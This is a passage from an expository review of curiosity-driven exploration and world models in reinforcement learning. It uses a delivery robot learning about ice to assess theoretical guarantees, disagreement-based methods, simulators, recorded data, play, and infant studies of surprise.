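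The delivery robot could achieve any one of these without the others. It might drive down every street in town without braking hard, and learn nothing about stopping distances. It might score well on its usual route with a model that is accurate only there. Its average prediction error might fall while its predictions about ice stay wrong, because few of the test transitions involve ice. A good test would use transitions the agent did not choose, give each method the same amount of experience, and report results for dangerous situations separately. It would also include an agent that moves at random, since several curiosity rewards did worse than random movement in Bhaskara and Wang's grid world.

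### What the theory guarantees

In a small enough world, an agent that explores without a task can prepare for any task. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) prove this for a two-phase procedure in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first explores without receiving any reward. It then stops acting and uses only the data it has collected to find a good policy for a new reward function. The result holds for any reward function, even one that an adversary designs.

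Their world has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps before the agent starts afresh. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that get there as often as possible.
2. Choose among all these policies at random and record the resulting episodes.
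3. Estimate every transition probability by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan in this estimated model.

With high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by at most ε, and this holds for every reward function at once. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks, the number of episodes is proportional to

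H⁵S²A / ε²

Doubling the number of states or halving the permitted error quadruples the data needed, while doubling the number of actions only doubles it. Jin and colleagues prove that every algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes, so better algorithms can reduce the dependence on H but not on S.

An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only about H²SA/ε² episodes, so preparing for every task takes S times as many. If the robot's world had 1,000 states and one delivery route took 10,000 episodes to learn, preparing for any task would take on the order of ten million. More episodes are needed because an agent with a known reward only has to learn how good each action's outcome is on average, while an agent whose reward could later be attached to any set of states has to learn the probability of every possible next state.

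Later work found better algorithms and looked beyond small tables of states. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* describes how Ménard and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual visit-count bonus of 1/√n with 1/n and reduced the dependence on H. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied worlds whose transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. In these worlds, the data needed grow with d² whether or not the agent knows its reward, so not knowing it no longer requires extra data. This result depends on the transition probabilities being linear. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites a proof that if only the values of the best actions are linear in the features, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H.

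Even in a small world, the guarantee does not make the model accurate everywhere. Some states are so hard to reach that the agent cannot collect enough data about them, so the algorithm ignores any state that no policy reaches with a probability of at least δ = ε/(2SH²). The agent can lose at most H in reward each time it visits an ignored state, and there are at most S × H combinations of state and step, so the total loss is at most S × H × δ × H = ε/2. With 1,000 states, 100 steps and ε = 1, δ is one in 20 million.

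This calculation requires every reward to lie between 0 and 1. If a rare crash is 1,000 times as bad as a late delivery, engineers have to shrink all the rewards to fit the crash in that range. To keep the same standard for deliveries, they must also divide ε by 1,000. The data needed grow with 1/ε², so the robot needs a million times as many episodes.

The proof also assumes that the agent sees exactly which state it is in, so it can estimate probabilities by counting, and enough visits make those estimates accurate. This guarantee does not extend to a neural network that learns from camera images, because different states can look the same. The algorithm is also a poor guide to safe behaviour, because it seeks out every state it can reach, including lying on its side in the road, and relies on starting each episode unharmed.

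### Planning toward disagreement

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, brought the two-phase idea to agents that learn from images. Pathak and colleagues had already used ensemble disagreement as a reward, but only over short horizons. The new agent, Plan2Explore, uses imagined rollouts to find disagreement many steps away. It works as follows:

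1. Collect a few episodes with random actions.
2. Train a world model on all the data so far. The model compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change.
3. On the same data, train five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the current internal state and action.
4. Train an exploration policy inside the world model, rewarding each imagined step by the variance of the five predictions.
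5. Run that policy in the environment, add the new data to the old, and return to step 2.

Once exploration ends, the researchers supply a reward function. The agent labels its stored data with rewards, learns to predict them, and trains a task policy in imagined rollouts without acting in the environment again.

Planning ahead matters because the agent may have to pass through familiar states before it reaches any disagreement. If the ice rink is ten minutes away, a robot that looks only one step ahead has no reason to go there. Sekar and colleagues tested a version that could seek disagreement only one step beyond states it had already visited, and it did worse. But planning ahead also exposes the agent to the problem Berger and colleagues found, in which disagreement fades during long rollouts while the error keeps growing.

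The reward approximates expected information gain. Each of the five networks predicts an average outcome and assumes the same amount of noise around it everywhere, so the agent can seek information by going where the predicted averages differ most. Sekar and colleagues note that this disagreement measures information only about the average outcome. Suppose half of all dark patches are icy, and the robot takes 2 metres to stop on ice and 0.35 metres otherwise. Once the five networks agree on an average of about 1.2 metres, the reward disappears, even if the agent has never learned that the robot either stops promptly or slides into the road.

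The experiments covered 20 simulated control tasks in which the agent saw only small images of its own body. With no further practice, Plan2Explore nearly matched Dreamer, which has a similar world model but received the task's reward throughout training, and it beat Dreamer on a hopping task. A test with a simulated cheetah is more informative about the model. After training on running forwards, Dreamer did about as badly as random exploration at running backwards and at flipping in either direction. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

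This is good indirect evidence that curiosity improved the model. The task policies learned entirely from imagined rollouts, so they could hardly have worked if the model's predictions had been badly wrong in the states the policies passed through. But Sekar and colleagues judged the model by these scores and did not compare its predictions with held-out transitions. The scores are also weak evidence of the model's accuracy in states that a good runner never enters, such as falling over.

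Later researchers have applied disagreement to other kinds of world model. According to *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026), Sancaktar and colleagues (2022) extended it to models that represent separate objects, which let an agent manipulate several objects without practising the task. Feng and colleagues' method draws several possible futures from a single model and favours plans whose futures differ. This helps a robot find a fridge it cannot yet see, and raised success rates by up to 22% over an earlier model. However, the futures can differ because something is hidden or random, even if the model is right about how the world works. The method uses the differences to choose plans, so its success does not show that exploration improved the model.

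### Driving further without crashing less

Liu and colleagues use disagreement both to collect data and to choose which imagined rollouts the policy learns from. They added this to DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. For each state and action, five small networks again supply a variance, which the agent receives as an intrinsic reward on top of the task reward.

Disagreement normally rises as a rollout goes on, so the filter keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each imagined step and flags a state if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step. The policy does not learn from a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged, but it can still learn from rollouts that enter unfamiliar territory only briefly.

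Only the intrinsic reward can correct the world model, because only the reward changes what data the agent collects. The filter keeps false predictions out of the policy's training but does not correct them. Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a highway in CARLA, a driving simulator, and each beat DreamerV3 on its own, so some of the improvement can occur without curiosity.

The results after 100,000 training steps show how a better score can hide a lack of progress on safety. The fifth column divides average crash intensity by average distance:

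| Agent | Episode reward | Distance (m) | Crash intensity | Crash intensity per metre | Average braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 | 2449 | 6.3 | 1.29% |
| MuDreamer | 382 | 399 | 2996 | 7.5 | 1.07% |
| HarmonyDream | 413 | 426 | 3128 | 7.3 | 0.87% |
| Liu and colleagues' agent | 476 | 502 | 3064 | 6.1 | 0.42% |

The new agent earned 27% more reward than DreamerV3 and drove 28% further, but its crash intensity was 25% higher. If crash intensity adds up over an episode, the two agents crashed about equally hard per metre. Liu and colleagues see the new agent's low steering and braking figures as signs of stable, efficient control. They may be right, but if the agent braked a third as much and still crashed about as hard per metre, it isn't clear that it learned to anticipate hazards.

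The agent also beat DreamerV3 on all six robot-control tasks and all five Atari games in the study, although Liu and colleagues had picked tasks on which DreamerV3 does poorly. Other methods beat the new agent at spinning an object with a finger, running with four legs and playing Gopher. The paper's evidence about the model is a plot in which the new agent's internal states cover a larger area than DreamerV3's. The plot measures coverage, and part of the difference could come from how each model encodes the road. The paper does not report prediction error on held-out transitions.

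Disagreement can also guide a driving agent's exploration before it has any task. *InDRiVE* (March 2025) describes an agent that explored CARLA this way to train a general world model, then fine-tuned its policy for specific driving tasks.

In a December follow-up with the same name, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) strictly tested this approach. The agent explored one simulated town for 500,000 steps, then drove in a second town without further training. For the 10,000 steps of task practice, they froze the world model and trained only the policy and a predictor of the task reward, so any success had to depend on what the model had learned through curiosity. They also compared disagreement with the feature-space reward of Pathak and colleagues and with random network distillation, using the same world model and amount of experience. Disagreement transferred best to the new town and produced robust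 collision avoidance after the short practice.

Freezing the model makes this better evidence about the model than a score from an agent that keeps learning everything at once. But Khanzada and Kwon still infer the model's quality from driving performance, and their set-up left out much of what matters on ice. They fixed the brake at zero to keep the set of actions small, so the car could slow down only by coasting, and the agent could not learn what happens when a car brakes hard on ice, however curious it was. Its input was an image that marks each pixel by category, such as road or vehicle, so an icy road looks the same as a dry one unless ice has its own category.

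### Agents that predict in words

Curiosity can also guide agents built on vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. *What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that describes what it sees, reasons about it, predicts the next state in words and then acts. The method, GLANCE, uses a small network called a *projector* to convert the model's internal representation of the prediction into the format of an image encoding. The agent earns a reward proportional to the squared distance between the converted prediction and the encoding of the next image.

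Li and colleagues trained a model with about three billion parameters on five kinds of task, including box-pushing puzzles, finding objects indoors and controlling a robot arm. Curiosity raised the overall score from 0.81 to 0.86 when the agent also received detailed feedback on its reasoning, and from 0.76 to 0.80 when it did not. The robot arm task scored 0.97 with detailed feedback, with or without curiosity. With a cruder method that assigned credit to whole turns, curiosity raised the overall score from 0.55 to 0.69, and much of that gain came from the robot arm task, while indoor navigation fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Too large a curiosity reward lowered performance. The scores are success rates, along with image similarity for a drawing task, so they don't measure the accuracy of the agent's written predictions.

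The method's reward is hard to interpret as a measure of the model's errors because it also rises whenever the projector is reset. The projector learned so quickly that the reward faded early in training, so Li and colleagues reset the projector to random weights whenever its error stopped changing. The error then jumped, even in familiar states, because the projector was new and not because the agent had become worse at predicting the world. Success rates rose after each reset, so the resets evidently helped training. But engineers who used this reward to decide where a robot needs practice would have to ignore it after every reset.

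### Direct measurements of accuracy

Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, measured a model's error on data the agent had not collected. Their system, DySCOVER, controls a simulated robot arm with a five-fingered hand. It trains a visual model to compress and reconstruct camera images, and a world model to predict how the compressed image changes after an action. A policy then chooses movements using only intrinsic rewards.

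They compared several rewards. Visual curiosity pays the agent for images that the visual model reconstructs badly, and predictive curiosity pays it for transitions that the world model predicts badly. DySCOVER combines them, and its adjusted version counts a prediction error only to the extent that it exceeds the error expected in that situation, an idea similar to the one behind Curiosity-Critic. After 10 million steps, the researchers measured how well each visual model reconstructed 3,000 images of the arm in random positions:

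| Source of the reward | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻⁴) | Change from visual curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.08 | +25.9% |
| Visual curiosity | 3.24 | – |
| Predictive curiosity | 3.12 | −3.7% |
| Both, with raw prediction error | 3.02 | −6.8% |
| Both, with adjusted prediction error | 2.77 | −14.5% |

DySCOVER with the adjusted reward also needed about 4 million steps to reach the error that visual curiosity reached after 10 million. Across three random seeds in the main comparison, the standard deviations were 1.8% and 4.1% of the average error, well below the gap between the two methods. The improvement was smaller on other robots, at 9.5% for one arm and 3.2% in a shorter test with a different gripper.

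Later the researchers put objects in the scene. Over another million steps, DySCOVER moved objects more often and farther than visual curiosity did, and its model's error was 17% lower on the parts of the image that showed objects. This fits the premise well, since the agent that interacted more with the new objects also had a model that represented them better.

But the 3,000 images test whether the visual model can describe a scene, not whether DySCOVER can predict what an action will do to it. DySCOVER could reproduce a sharp picture of a cup at the edge of a table and still be wrong about what happens when the hand pushes it. Zarifis and colleagues used the world model's prediction error as a reward but did not report it on held-out transitions, and they left tests on practical tasks to future work. They also found that raw prediction error encouraged large, jerky movements, because those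 change the image most and are hardest to predict. The adjusted reward produced smoother motion, which would matter on a real arm.

*WorldLLM* (2025) comes closer to testing the premise by measuring how well a language model predicts the outcomes of actions. One part of the system collects transitions, another writes hypotheses to explain them, and the language model uses those hypotheses to make predictions. With a curiosity reward that drew on knowledge of the environment, the predictions became significantly better than with randomly collected data, but not as good as with an ideal set. With another curiosity reward, the system mainly collected the simplest and most common kind of transition, and its hypotheses explained only that kind. So curiosity can improve predictions of what actions do, but which predictions improve depends on the reward.

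### Why the environment matters

Curiosity gave Zarifis and colleagues' robot arm a clearly more accurate world model than random movement did, but it often did worse than random movement in Bhaskara and Wang's grid world. This is probably largely because half the grid world was unpredictable, whereas the arm explored an empty scene in which only its own movements changed the image.

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) let DreamerV3 agents explore small grid worlds that varied in randomness. The agents explored using only intrinsic rewards and were then tested on a task in new layouts. Rewards for novelty and information gain worked best in predictable worlds. Where walls or balls moved at random, the agent did better with a reward for *empowerment*, which measures how much control its actions give it over what happens next. The agent rewarded for information gain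 watched the random movements and rarely reached the goal.

True information gain shouldn't have this effect, since it fades once the agent has learned the odds. The measure in this experiment was different. It compared the model's prediction of its next internal state with its estimate after seeing the next image:

r = KL[ estimate after seeing the image ‖ prediction before seeing it ]

An information-gain reward can measure how much the agent learns about its present situation rather than about the rules of the world. Each time a wall moves at random, the agent learns something from the image that it could not have predicted, so the reward stays high even if its model has the correct probabilities. An agent rewarded for this kind of information gain can therefore still have the noisy TV problem.

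Mantiuk and colleagues also tested a simpler agent, which kept a table of transition counts, in a grid with patches of slippery ice next to lava. Of the rewards they tried, information gain led this agent to discover the most states. But the agent also died often under this reward, because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slide, and sometimes slid into the lava. Adding empowerment to the reward produced more discoveries per death, because the agent avoided the ice once it learned that it could not control its movements there. This made the agent safer, but it also stopped the agent from practising on the surface where the delivery robot most needs to learn.

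## Where the correcting information comes from

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that an agent can correct its world model where mistakes do little harm. The correcting information has to come from outside the model. Imagined rollouts are the safest place to make mistakes, since a robot that falls over in one breaks nothing, but they contain no evidence about the world beyond what the agent already has. The main candidates are a simulator, recorded data, a small number of real trials, and play.

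### Why imagination adds no evidence

An agent collects data from the world, fits a model to them and then generates rollouts, using random numbers to pick among the outcomes the model considers possible. The world affects the rollouts only through the data. Anyone who already has the data therefore learns nothing more about the world from the rollouts:

p(world | data, rollouts) = p(world | data)

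This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Processing data can preserve or lose the information they carry about their source, but it can't add any. Facts that engineers build into the model, such as laws of physics, count as part of the data here.

An agent that treats its own simulated rollouts as evidence becomes overconfident. Suppose the robot has crossed ten frosty patches and slipped on one, when the true risk of slipping is 30%. It estimates the risk at 10%, with a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, so it has good reason to be unsure. The true risk is about two standard errors away. The robot then simulates a thousand more crossings, slips in about a hundred of them, and adds them all to its data. The estimate stays at 10%, but the standard error falls to 0.9 points, which puts the true risk about 21 standard errors away.

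Rollouts can still expose contradictions, for example if the model predicts that the robot has stopped but also that its wheel sensors will keep registering movement. At least one of those predictions must be wrong, though the rollout doesn't show which. Rollouts from an ensemble can also show where the models disagree, and so where real data would help, although Berger and colleagues found that this signal fades in long rollouts.

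Most importantly, rollouts can improve the policy. A robot may have data showing that it needs twice the distance to stop on wet paving, yet still brake too late in the rain because it hasn't used those data to work out where to brake on its route. It can do this by simulating different braking points.

### Planning and learning in Dyna

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes an agent design called Dyna, which dates from 1990 and separates these two jobs clearly. The agent repeats the following steps:

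1. Decide whether the next step will be real or imagined.
2. Start from the current state if it is real, or from any chosen state if it is imagined.
3. Choose an action, and get the next state and reward from the world or from the world model.
4. If the step was real, update the world model.
5. In either case, update the policy and the estimated value of the starting state.

Imagined steps change what the agent does, but only real steps change what it believes about the world.

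Sutton tested Dyna in a maze on a 6 × 9 grid, with 0, 10 or 100 imagined planning steps for every real step. With 100, the agent usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without planning steps had learned only the last move before the goal, while the agent with 100 had already used them to learn a policy for much of the maze.

Sutton then changed the maze while the agents were using it. In one experiment, he blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two of the three agents found the new route after about 800 more steps. In the other, he left the familiar route open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only one agent found it. That agent received a bonus proportional to √n for an action it had not tried in the actual maze for n steps, so it kept retesting old assumptions. The other agents' models still had a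 wall where the shortcut was, so planning with those models could not reveal the opening. The bonus slightly reduced the agent's reward while the maze stayed the same.

The two experiments show that an agent whose model is too optimistic acts on it and discovers the error, while an agent whose model is too pessimistic avoids the situations it is wrong about and may never discover the error. The delivery robot's model is too optimistic about ice, so the first icy crossing will correct it, but possibly through a collision. The robot needs another source of information that can correct the model sooner and with less harm.

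### A simulator

A hand-built simulator can give the robot information that its own data lack, because the people who wrote it knew something about ice. In the simplest physics, the stopping distance is

distance = v² / 2μg

where v is the speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres a second this gives about a third of a metre on dry paving and 2 metres on ice. The robot can brake thousands of times at every combination of speed and friction, and learn the whole relationship without damaging anything. The costs are engineers' time and computing.

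What the robot learns this way is how the simulator behaves. Its remaining error has two parts:

model's error about the world ≤ model's error about the simulator + simulator's error about the world

Practice can reduce the first part to almost nothing, but it doesn't reduce the second. If the builders set the friction of ice at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the robot will learn to expect a stop in 1 metre, and further practice will make it more certain of that distance. Yang points out that hand-coded simulators for robots differ from reality in images and physics, and that simulations in science often leave out complications that matter in real experiments.

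Yang therefore prefers simulators learned from real data. These can capture details that engineers didn't think to write down, but the argument about imagination applies to them too. If a simulator is learned only from the robot's own dry-weather logs, practising in it can't teach the robot about ice. Adding data from colder places can make that possible.

### Recorded data and observation

The robot's owner could buy logs from a company that runs similar robots in a snowier city. Those robots have already slid, so the owner's robot can learn from their accidents without causing new ones. Such data can correct errors about anything the recordings cover, and Xu and colleagues found that failures are especially valuable.

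Videos on the internet seldom include the actions that produced what they show, so a model can't learn directly from them what an action does. Yang suggests training a separate model to infer the missing actions, and asks laboratories and engineering teams to log their control inputs as well as their results. To see how far existing data could go, Yang also trained video models of four sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, on robot and human data. The training loss was still falling at the largest size, which shows that larger models fit the recordings better, but not that they predict the effects of actions that rarely appear in the recordings.

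*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes learning from observation much further by proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Developers would give the system a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, which would remove one reason for it to influence events. The proposal aims mainly to prevent humans from losing control of powerful agents that pursue their own goals.

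Scientist AI could still serve as a guardrail for the robot. It would estimate the probability that a plan would cause harm, and the robot could carry out the plan only if that probability was below a limit people had chosen. Bengio and colleagues also expect Scientist AI to design experiments for human scientists. But its estimates would be only as good as the evidence behind its theories, and observation alone can leave an important question about causes unanswered.

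Suppose the logs from the snowy city cover 1,000 stops by careful human operators, who brake gently whenever they suspect ice. The table shows how many of these stops ended with a slide into the road:

| Surface | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 of 800 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Icy | 3 of 5 (60%) | 19 of 95 (20%) |
| All stops | 11 of 805 (1.4%) | 20 of 195 (10.3%) |

If the logs don't record the surface, the robot has only the bottom row, where gentle braking looks about seven times as dangerous as hard braking. On ice, gentle braking is a third as dangerous. The bottom row is misleading because ice makes operators brake gently and also causes slides. More recordings of the same operators would only make the misleading percentages more precise.

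An experiment in which the robot tossed a coin to decide how to brake would settle the matter, because the surface could no longer influence the choice. With ice at one stop in ten, hard braking would lead to a slide 6.9% of the time and gentle braking 2.9%. But the robot would also end up in the road more often than if a careful operator chose how to brake.

Observation can sometimes answer causal questions without an experiment. If the logs recorded the surface, the robot could compare icy stops with each other, although here it would have only five cases of hard braking to learn from. A system that considers many theories, as Scientist AI would, could also find that two of them fit the data equally well and report its uncertainty. It could then design a test to distinguish them, but someone would still have to run it on real ice.

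### A few real trials

Yang proposes training agents mostly inside a world model to get the most out of each real trial. The model can also be used to test the agent before each deployment without using a real trial. When the agent acts in the real world, the results improve both the agent and the model, and the improved model is used in the next round of training. This is Dyna's loop on a larger scale, with one model intended for many tasks.

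Yang also wants the model to predict how much time and other resources each action takes, so that the agent can try the least demanding actions first. For example, at half a metre a second, the robot needs 13 centimetres to stop on ice and 2 centimetres on dry paving. It can measure this difference in an empty yard with little danger. If it has learned from a simulator that stopping distance grows with the square of speed, it can multiply the 13 centimetres by 16 to predict a slide of about 2 metres at its normal speed, which is four times as fast. The slow test lets the robot use a measured stopping distance in this calculation instead of the simulator's, which its builders might have got wrong.

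This works only if the relationship is right. Friction on real ice varies with temperature and speed, so a careful engineer would check the prediction with a few faster slides. The method also can't correct errors that nobody thinks to test. A robot limited to ten trials will waste them if its uncertainty estimate leads it to test unfamiliar but harmless cobblestones. When trials are few, the choice of each one matters more, so curiosity and an accurate estimate of where the model is weak both become more valuable.

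Each trial also carries some risk, which the robot can reduce by starting from a policy already known to be safe. Yang rejects the alternative of doing far more learning in the real world as too expensive and unsafe for fields such as robotics, but gives this objection only one sentence. Yang also acknowledges that an agent can learn to exploit flaws in a simulated environment, and recommends continual calibration against real logs, which means real trials would have to continue even under this proposal.

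### Play

Young animals run many unplanned trials when they play. Biologists usually classify behaviour as play when it has little immediate use and the animal does it spontaneously, apparently for its own sake. The movements are often exaggerated, incomplete or in an unusual order, and the animal repeats them with variations. Play happens mostly when the animal is well fed and free from stress. Wrestling puppies use many of the movements of a real fight, but they hold back their bites and start again after each fall.

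An agent learns from play by acting in an environment, so what it learns depends on that environment. A robot playing in a simulator, for example, learns about the simulator. Play takes the agent into a wider range of situations than ordinary practice does, including some that engineers would not have included in a test plan.

The ice example fits one theory of why mammals play. In *Mammalian play* (2001), Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff propose that play prepares animals for unexpected events in which they suddenly lose control. On this view, a playing animal learns more movements for recovering when it loses its balance or falls over, and learns to cope emotionally with the shock. This would explain why animals handicap themselves in play, as when a stronger puppy rolls onto its back. *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain* (2014) takes a similar view and adds that young animals experience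 this loss of control in a setting they find rewarding.

If the theory is right, play corrects a part of the model that careful practice does not. A robot that only rehearses good stops learns little about what happens after its wheels lose their grip. It needs to know how its body moves during a spin and which commands still have any effect, and it can learn this only by losing control.

When animals play, they use up energy, hurt themselves and each other, and may fail to notice predators. The benefits of play are also disputed. Many skills develop in animals that have had little chance to play, so play may refine abilities instead of creating them. Healthy, well-fed animals also tend to play more, so it is hard to tell whether play made them more capable or was just a sign that they were doing well. The training theory is a plausible explanation for why animals play, but it is weak evidence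 that playful robots would be safer.

### Infants and surprising toys

Experiments with infants give more direct evidence that surprise can guide learning. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants aged 11 months in four experiments. In the first, 40 infants watched either an ordinary event or a seemingly impossible one. Some infants saw a toy roll down a ramp behind a screen, which then lifted to show that the toy had either stopped at a solid wall or apparently passed through it. Others saw a toy hidden behind one screen turn up behind another. Every infant had 10 seconds to look at the outcome.

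The experimenter then taught the infants to connect the toy with a sound, such as a squeak, by moving it up and down while the sound played. In the test, the toy and an unfamiliar object moved together while the same sound played. Infants who had learned the connection should have looked more at the toy than they had in silence. Those who had seen an impossible event did so, but those who had seen an ordinary event showed no sign of learning.

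Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. In one, 20 infants saw an impossible event and then heard a sound in the test that they had not been taught. They did not look more at the toy, so the earlier result was not just a general preference for the surprising object. In the other, ten infants saw an impossible event and were then taught about a different object, but they did not learn the lesson. Surprise improved learning about the object that had behaved strangely, but not about the object that came next.

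In the last experiment, another 40 infants had 60 seconds to explore the toy and a new object. Those who had seen an ordinary event explored both about equally, while those who had seen an impossible one preferred the toy. Infants who had seen the toy pass through a wall tended to bang it rather than drop it, more so than infants who had seen it stop. Those who had seen it seem to float in mid-air dropped it more. Stahl and Feigenson interpret these actions as tests of whether the toy was solid and whether it would fall.

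The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but each group had only ten infants, and the dropping result on its own narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Other research supports the finding that infants explore more after a surprise. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Sim and Xu in which 13-month-olds watched someone draw balls from two boxes, each containing many colours. The balls drawn from one box were all the same colour, and the infants later spent more time reaching into that box. This event was improbable but not impossible, so the effect doesn't seem to require a violation of basic physics.

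It is less certain whether infants are testing hypotheses. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* suggests that an unexpected change may simply make an infant try more varied actions. The infant would then gradually repeat the ones that revealed something. This account alone doesn't explain why banging followed one kind of surprise and dropping followed the other, unless the infants had already learned which action was informative. The simpler account is encouraging for engineers because a robot could discover useful tests without reasoning about hypotheses.

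Researchers also disagree about how to measure surprise. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, psychologists are still divided over whether infants look longer at impossible events because the events are impossible or because they look different. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured the pupils of 21 infants across four kinds of unexpected event and found no clear general response. These doubts affect Stahl and Feigenson's result less than many others, because Stahl and Feigenson gave every infant the same time to look and measured what the infants learned and did afterwards.

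The infants also differ from the delivery robot in that an adult showed each of them the surprising event, so they didn't have to find out for themselves where their predictions were wrong. The experiments show that a learner can make good use of a prediction error once it has occurred, but the robot has to identify the error before reaching the road.

### Protected childhood

Gopnik (2020) argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that long childhoods evolved partly to give the young a protected period in which to explore. Any learner has to divide its time between trying new things and using what already works. Exploring first is usually better, because the learner knows least at the start and has the most time left to use what it learns. Human children can explore first because adults feed and protect them. Even in foraging societies, children don't support themselves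 until they are at least 15, whereas chimpanzees gather as much food as they eat by about 7.

Protection also seems to encourage the young to take informative risks. Gopnik cites experiments in which young rats preferred to approach a signal that predicted a shock rather than one that predicted nothing, while adult rats did the opposite. The young rats were especially likely to approach when their mother was present, and researchers have found a similar effect in preschool children. Similarly, a robot could explore more boldly in a practice area with soft barriers and a person ready to stop it than it could on a street.

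Gopnik describes another experiment in which too much caution prevented learning. Adults and preschoolers placed blocks on a machine, where some blocks earned a reward and others a penalty. The penalty depended on two features together, so black striped blocks were penalized but black spotted and white striped ones were not. After a single penalty, adults tended to assume, for example, that all black blocks were bad. They stopped using those blocks and never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. The children kept trying everything, received some penalties and learned the rule.

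Gopnik calls the adults' situation a "learning trap". Unlike a state from which an agent can't return, the trap was one the adults could have escaped at any time, but they stayed in it because they didn't try another black block. Sutton's agents missed the shortcut for the same reason. The delivery robot could make the same mistake after its first slide by avoiding all dark, shiny paving, when most of it is only wet. The robot would be safer, but it would refuse many ordinary routes whenever it rained, and its model would never improve.

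The evidence for Gopnik's broader theory is mixed. Adults do better than children on most laboratory tasks, as Gopnik acknowledges, and are better at making useful new tools. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* states that children explore more than adults but that the cause of the change is unclear. *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* found, in two samples of about 80 children each, that those who reported less predictable childhoods were less likely to choose the more informative of two options. This fits the idea that protection encourages exploration, but the study can't show that unpredictability caused the difference.

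### An artificial agent that plays

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, built an agent to imitate infant play. They put it in a simulated room 10 metres square with one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders. The agent had no task and could turn, move around, and push or twist any object it could see within 2 metres.

The agent had two networks. In the most successful version, the first was an inverse model, like the one Pathak and colleagues used. Haber and colleagues call it a world model, although it infers past actions rather than predicting future states. The second network, the *self-model*, predicted how large the first network's errors would be over the next few steps for each action the agent might take. The agent favoured actions with large predicted errors.

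At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and its errors fell as it learned the effects of its own movements. Its errors rose again because it had discovered the objects, which were harder to understand. By the end it had an object within reach in about 60% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. In some runs with two objects, it learned to bring them together and play with both.

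Haber and colleagues then tested the first network on 4,800 examples that the playing agent had not collected, all involving objects. It identified the force on an object correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% after random behaviour. For twisting, accuracy rose only from 41.3% to 43.2%. When no object was near, the network recognised the agent's own movements almost as well as before, at 95.3% against 96.0%. This is useful evidence for the third premise, because the agent's choice of experience improved its accuracy on examples it hadn't chosen.

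The experiment also shows why an agent can learn more by playing than by watching. Haber and colleagues note that most recorded video is "boring" for a learner because little changes from one frame to the next. An agent that plays can make something happen. The random agent could also have done this, but it almost never encountered an object in the mostly empty room.

The agent still had a version of the noisy TV problem. When it pressed an object straight into the floor, the object stayed still however hard it pushed, so it could not infer the force from the images. Haber and colleagues tried measuring errors on learned features, as Pathak and colleagues had done, but could not tell whether this fully solved the problem. The room was simulated, so the agent could push hard without breaking anything, but it learned only about simulated objects.

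### The ice example with each source

The table compares what each source could do for the delivery robot before its first winter:

| Source | What it can correct | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How stopping distance depends on speed and friction | Engineering and computing time | Differences between simulated ice and real ice |
| Recorded data | Where ice forms, and how far similar robots have slid on it | Little, since other robots have already had the accidents | Manoeuvres that nobody recorded, and causes that the logs leave out |
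| A few real trials | How well the robot's own tyres grip real ice | Staff time and a small risk in each trial | Kinds of ice that nobody thinks to test |
| Play on an ice rink | What happens in spins and falls, and how to recover | A protected space, supervision and many falls | Traffic, kerbs, slopes and thin black ice |

A sensible owner would use the safer sources first. Logs from the snowy city would show which kinds of surface to worry about, the robot would learn the general effect of low friction in the simulator, and a few slow slides would measure the actual friction. The robot would then meet fewer surprises on the rink and fall less often.

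But simulators and recordings can only provide what someone has already learned about ice. Anything new has to come from a robot on real ice, so the fourth premise holds only where the robot can make real mistakes without serious damage. A rink with padded walls meets that condition for most falls, since the robot can get up and try again, but not for a fall that cracks the battery.

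## Curiosity in a world with irreversible mistakes

If the delivery robot falls on the ice rink and cracks its battery, it can't get up and try again. It is in a trap, which means nothing it does can undo the damage. Traps are a particular danger for a curious agent because it looks for situations whose outcomes it can't predict, and some of those outcomes may be permanent.

### Traps and ergodicity

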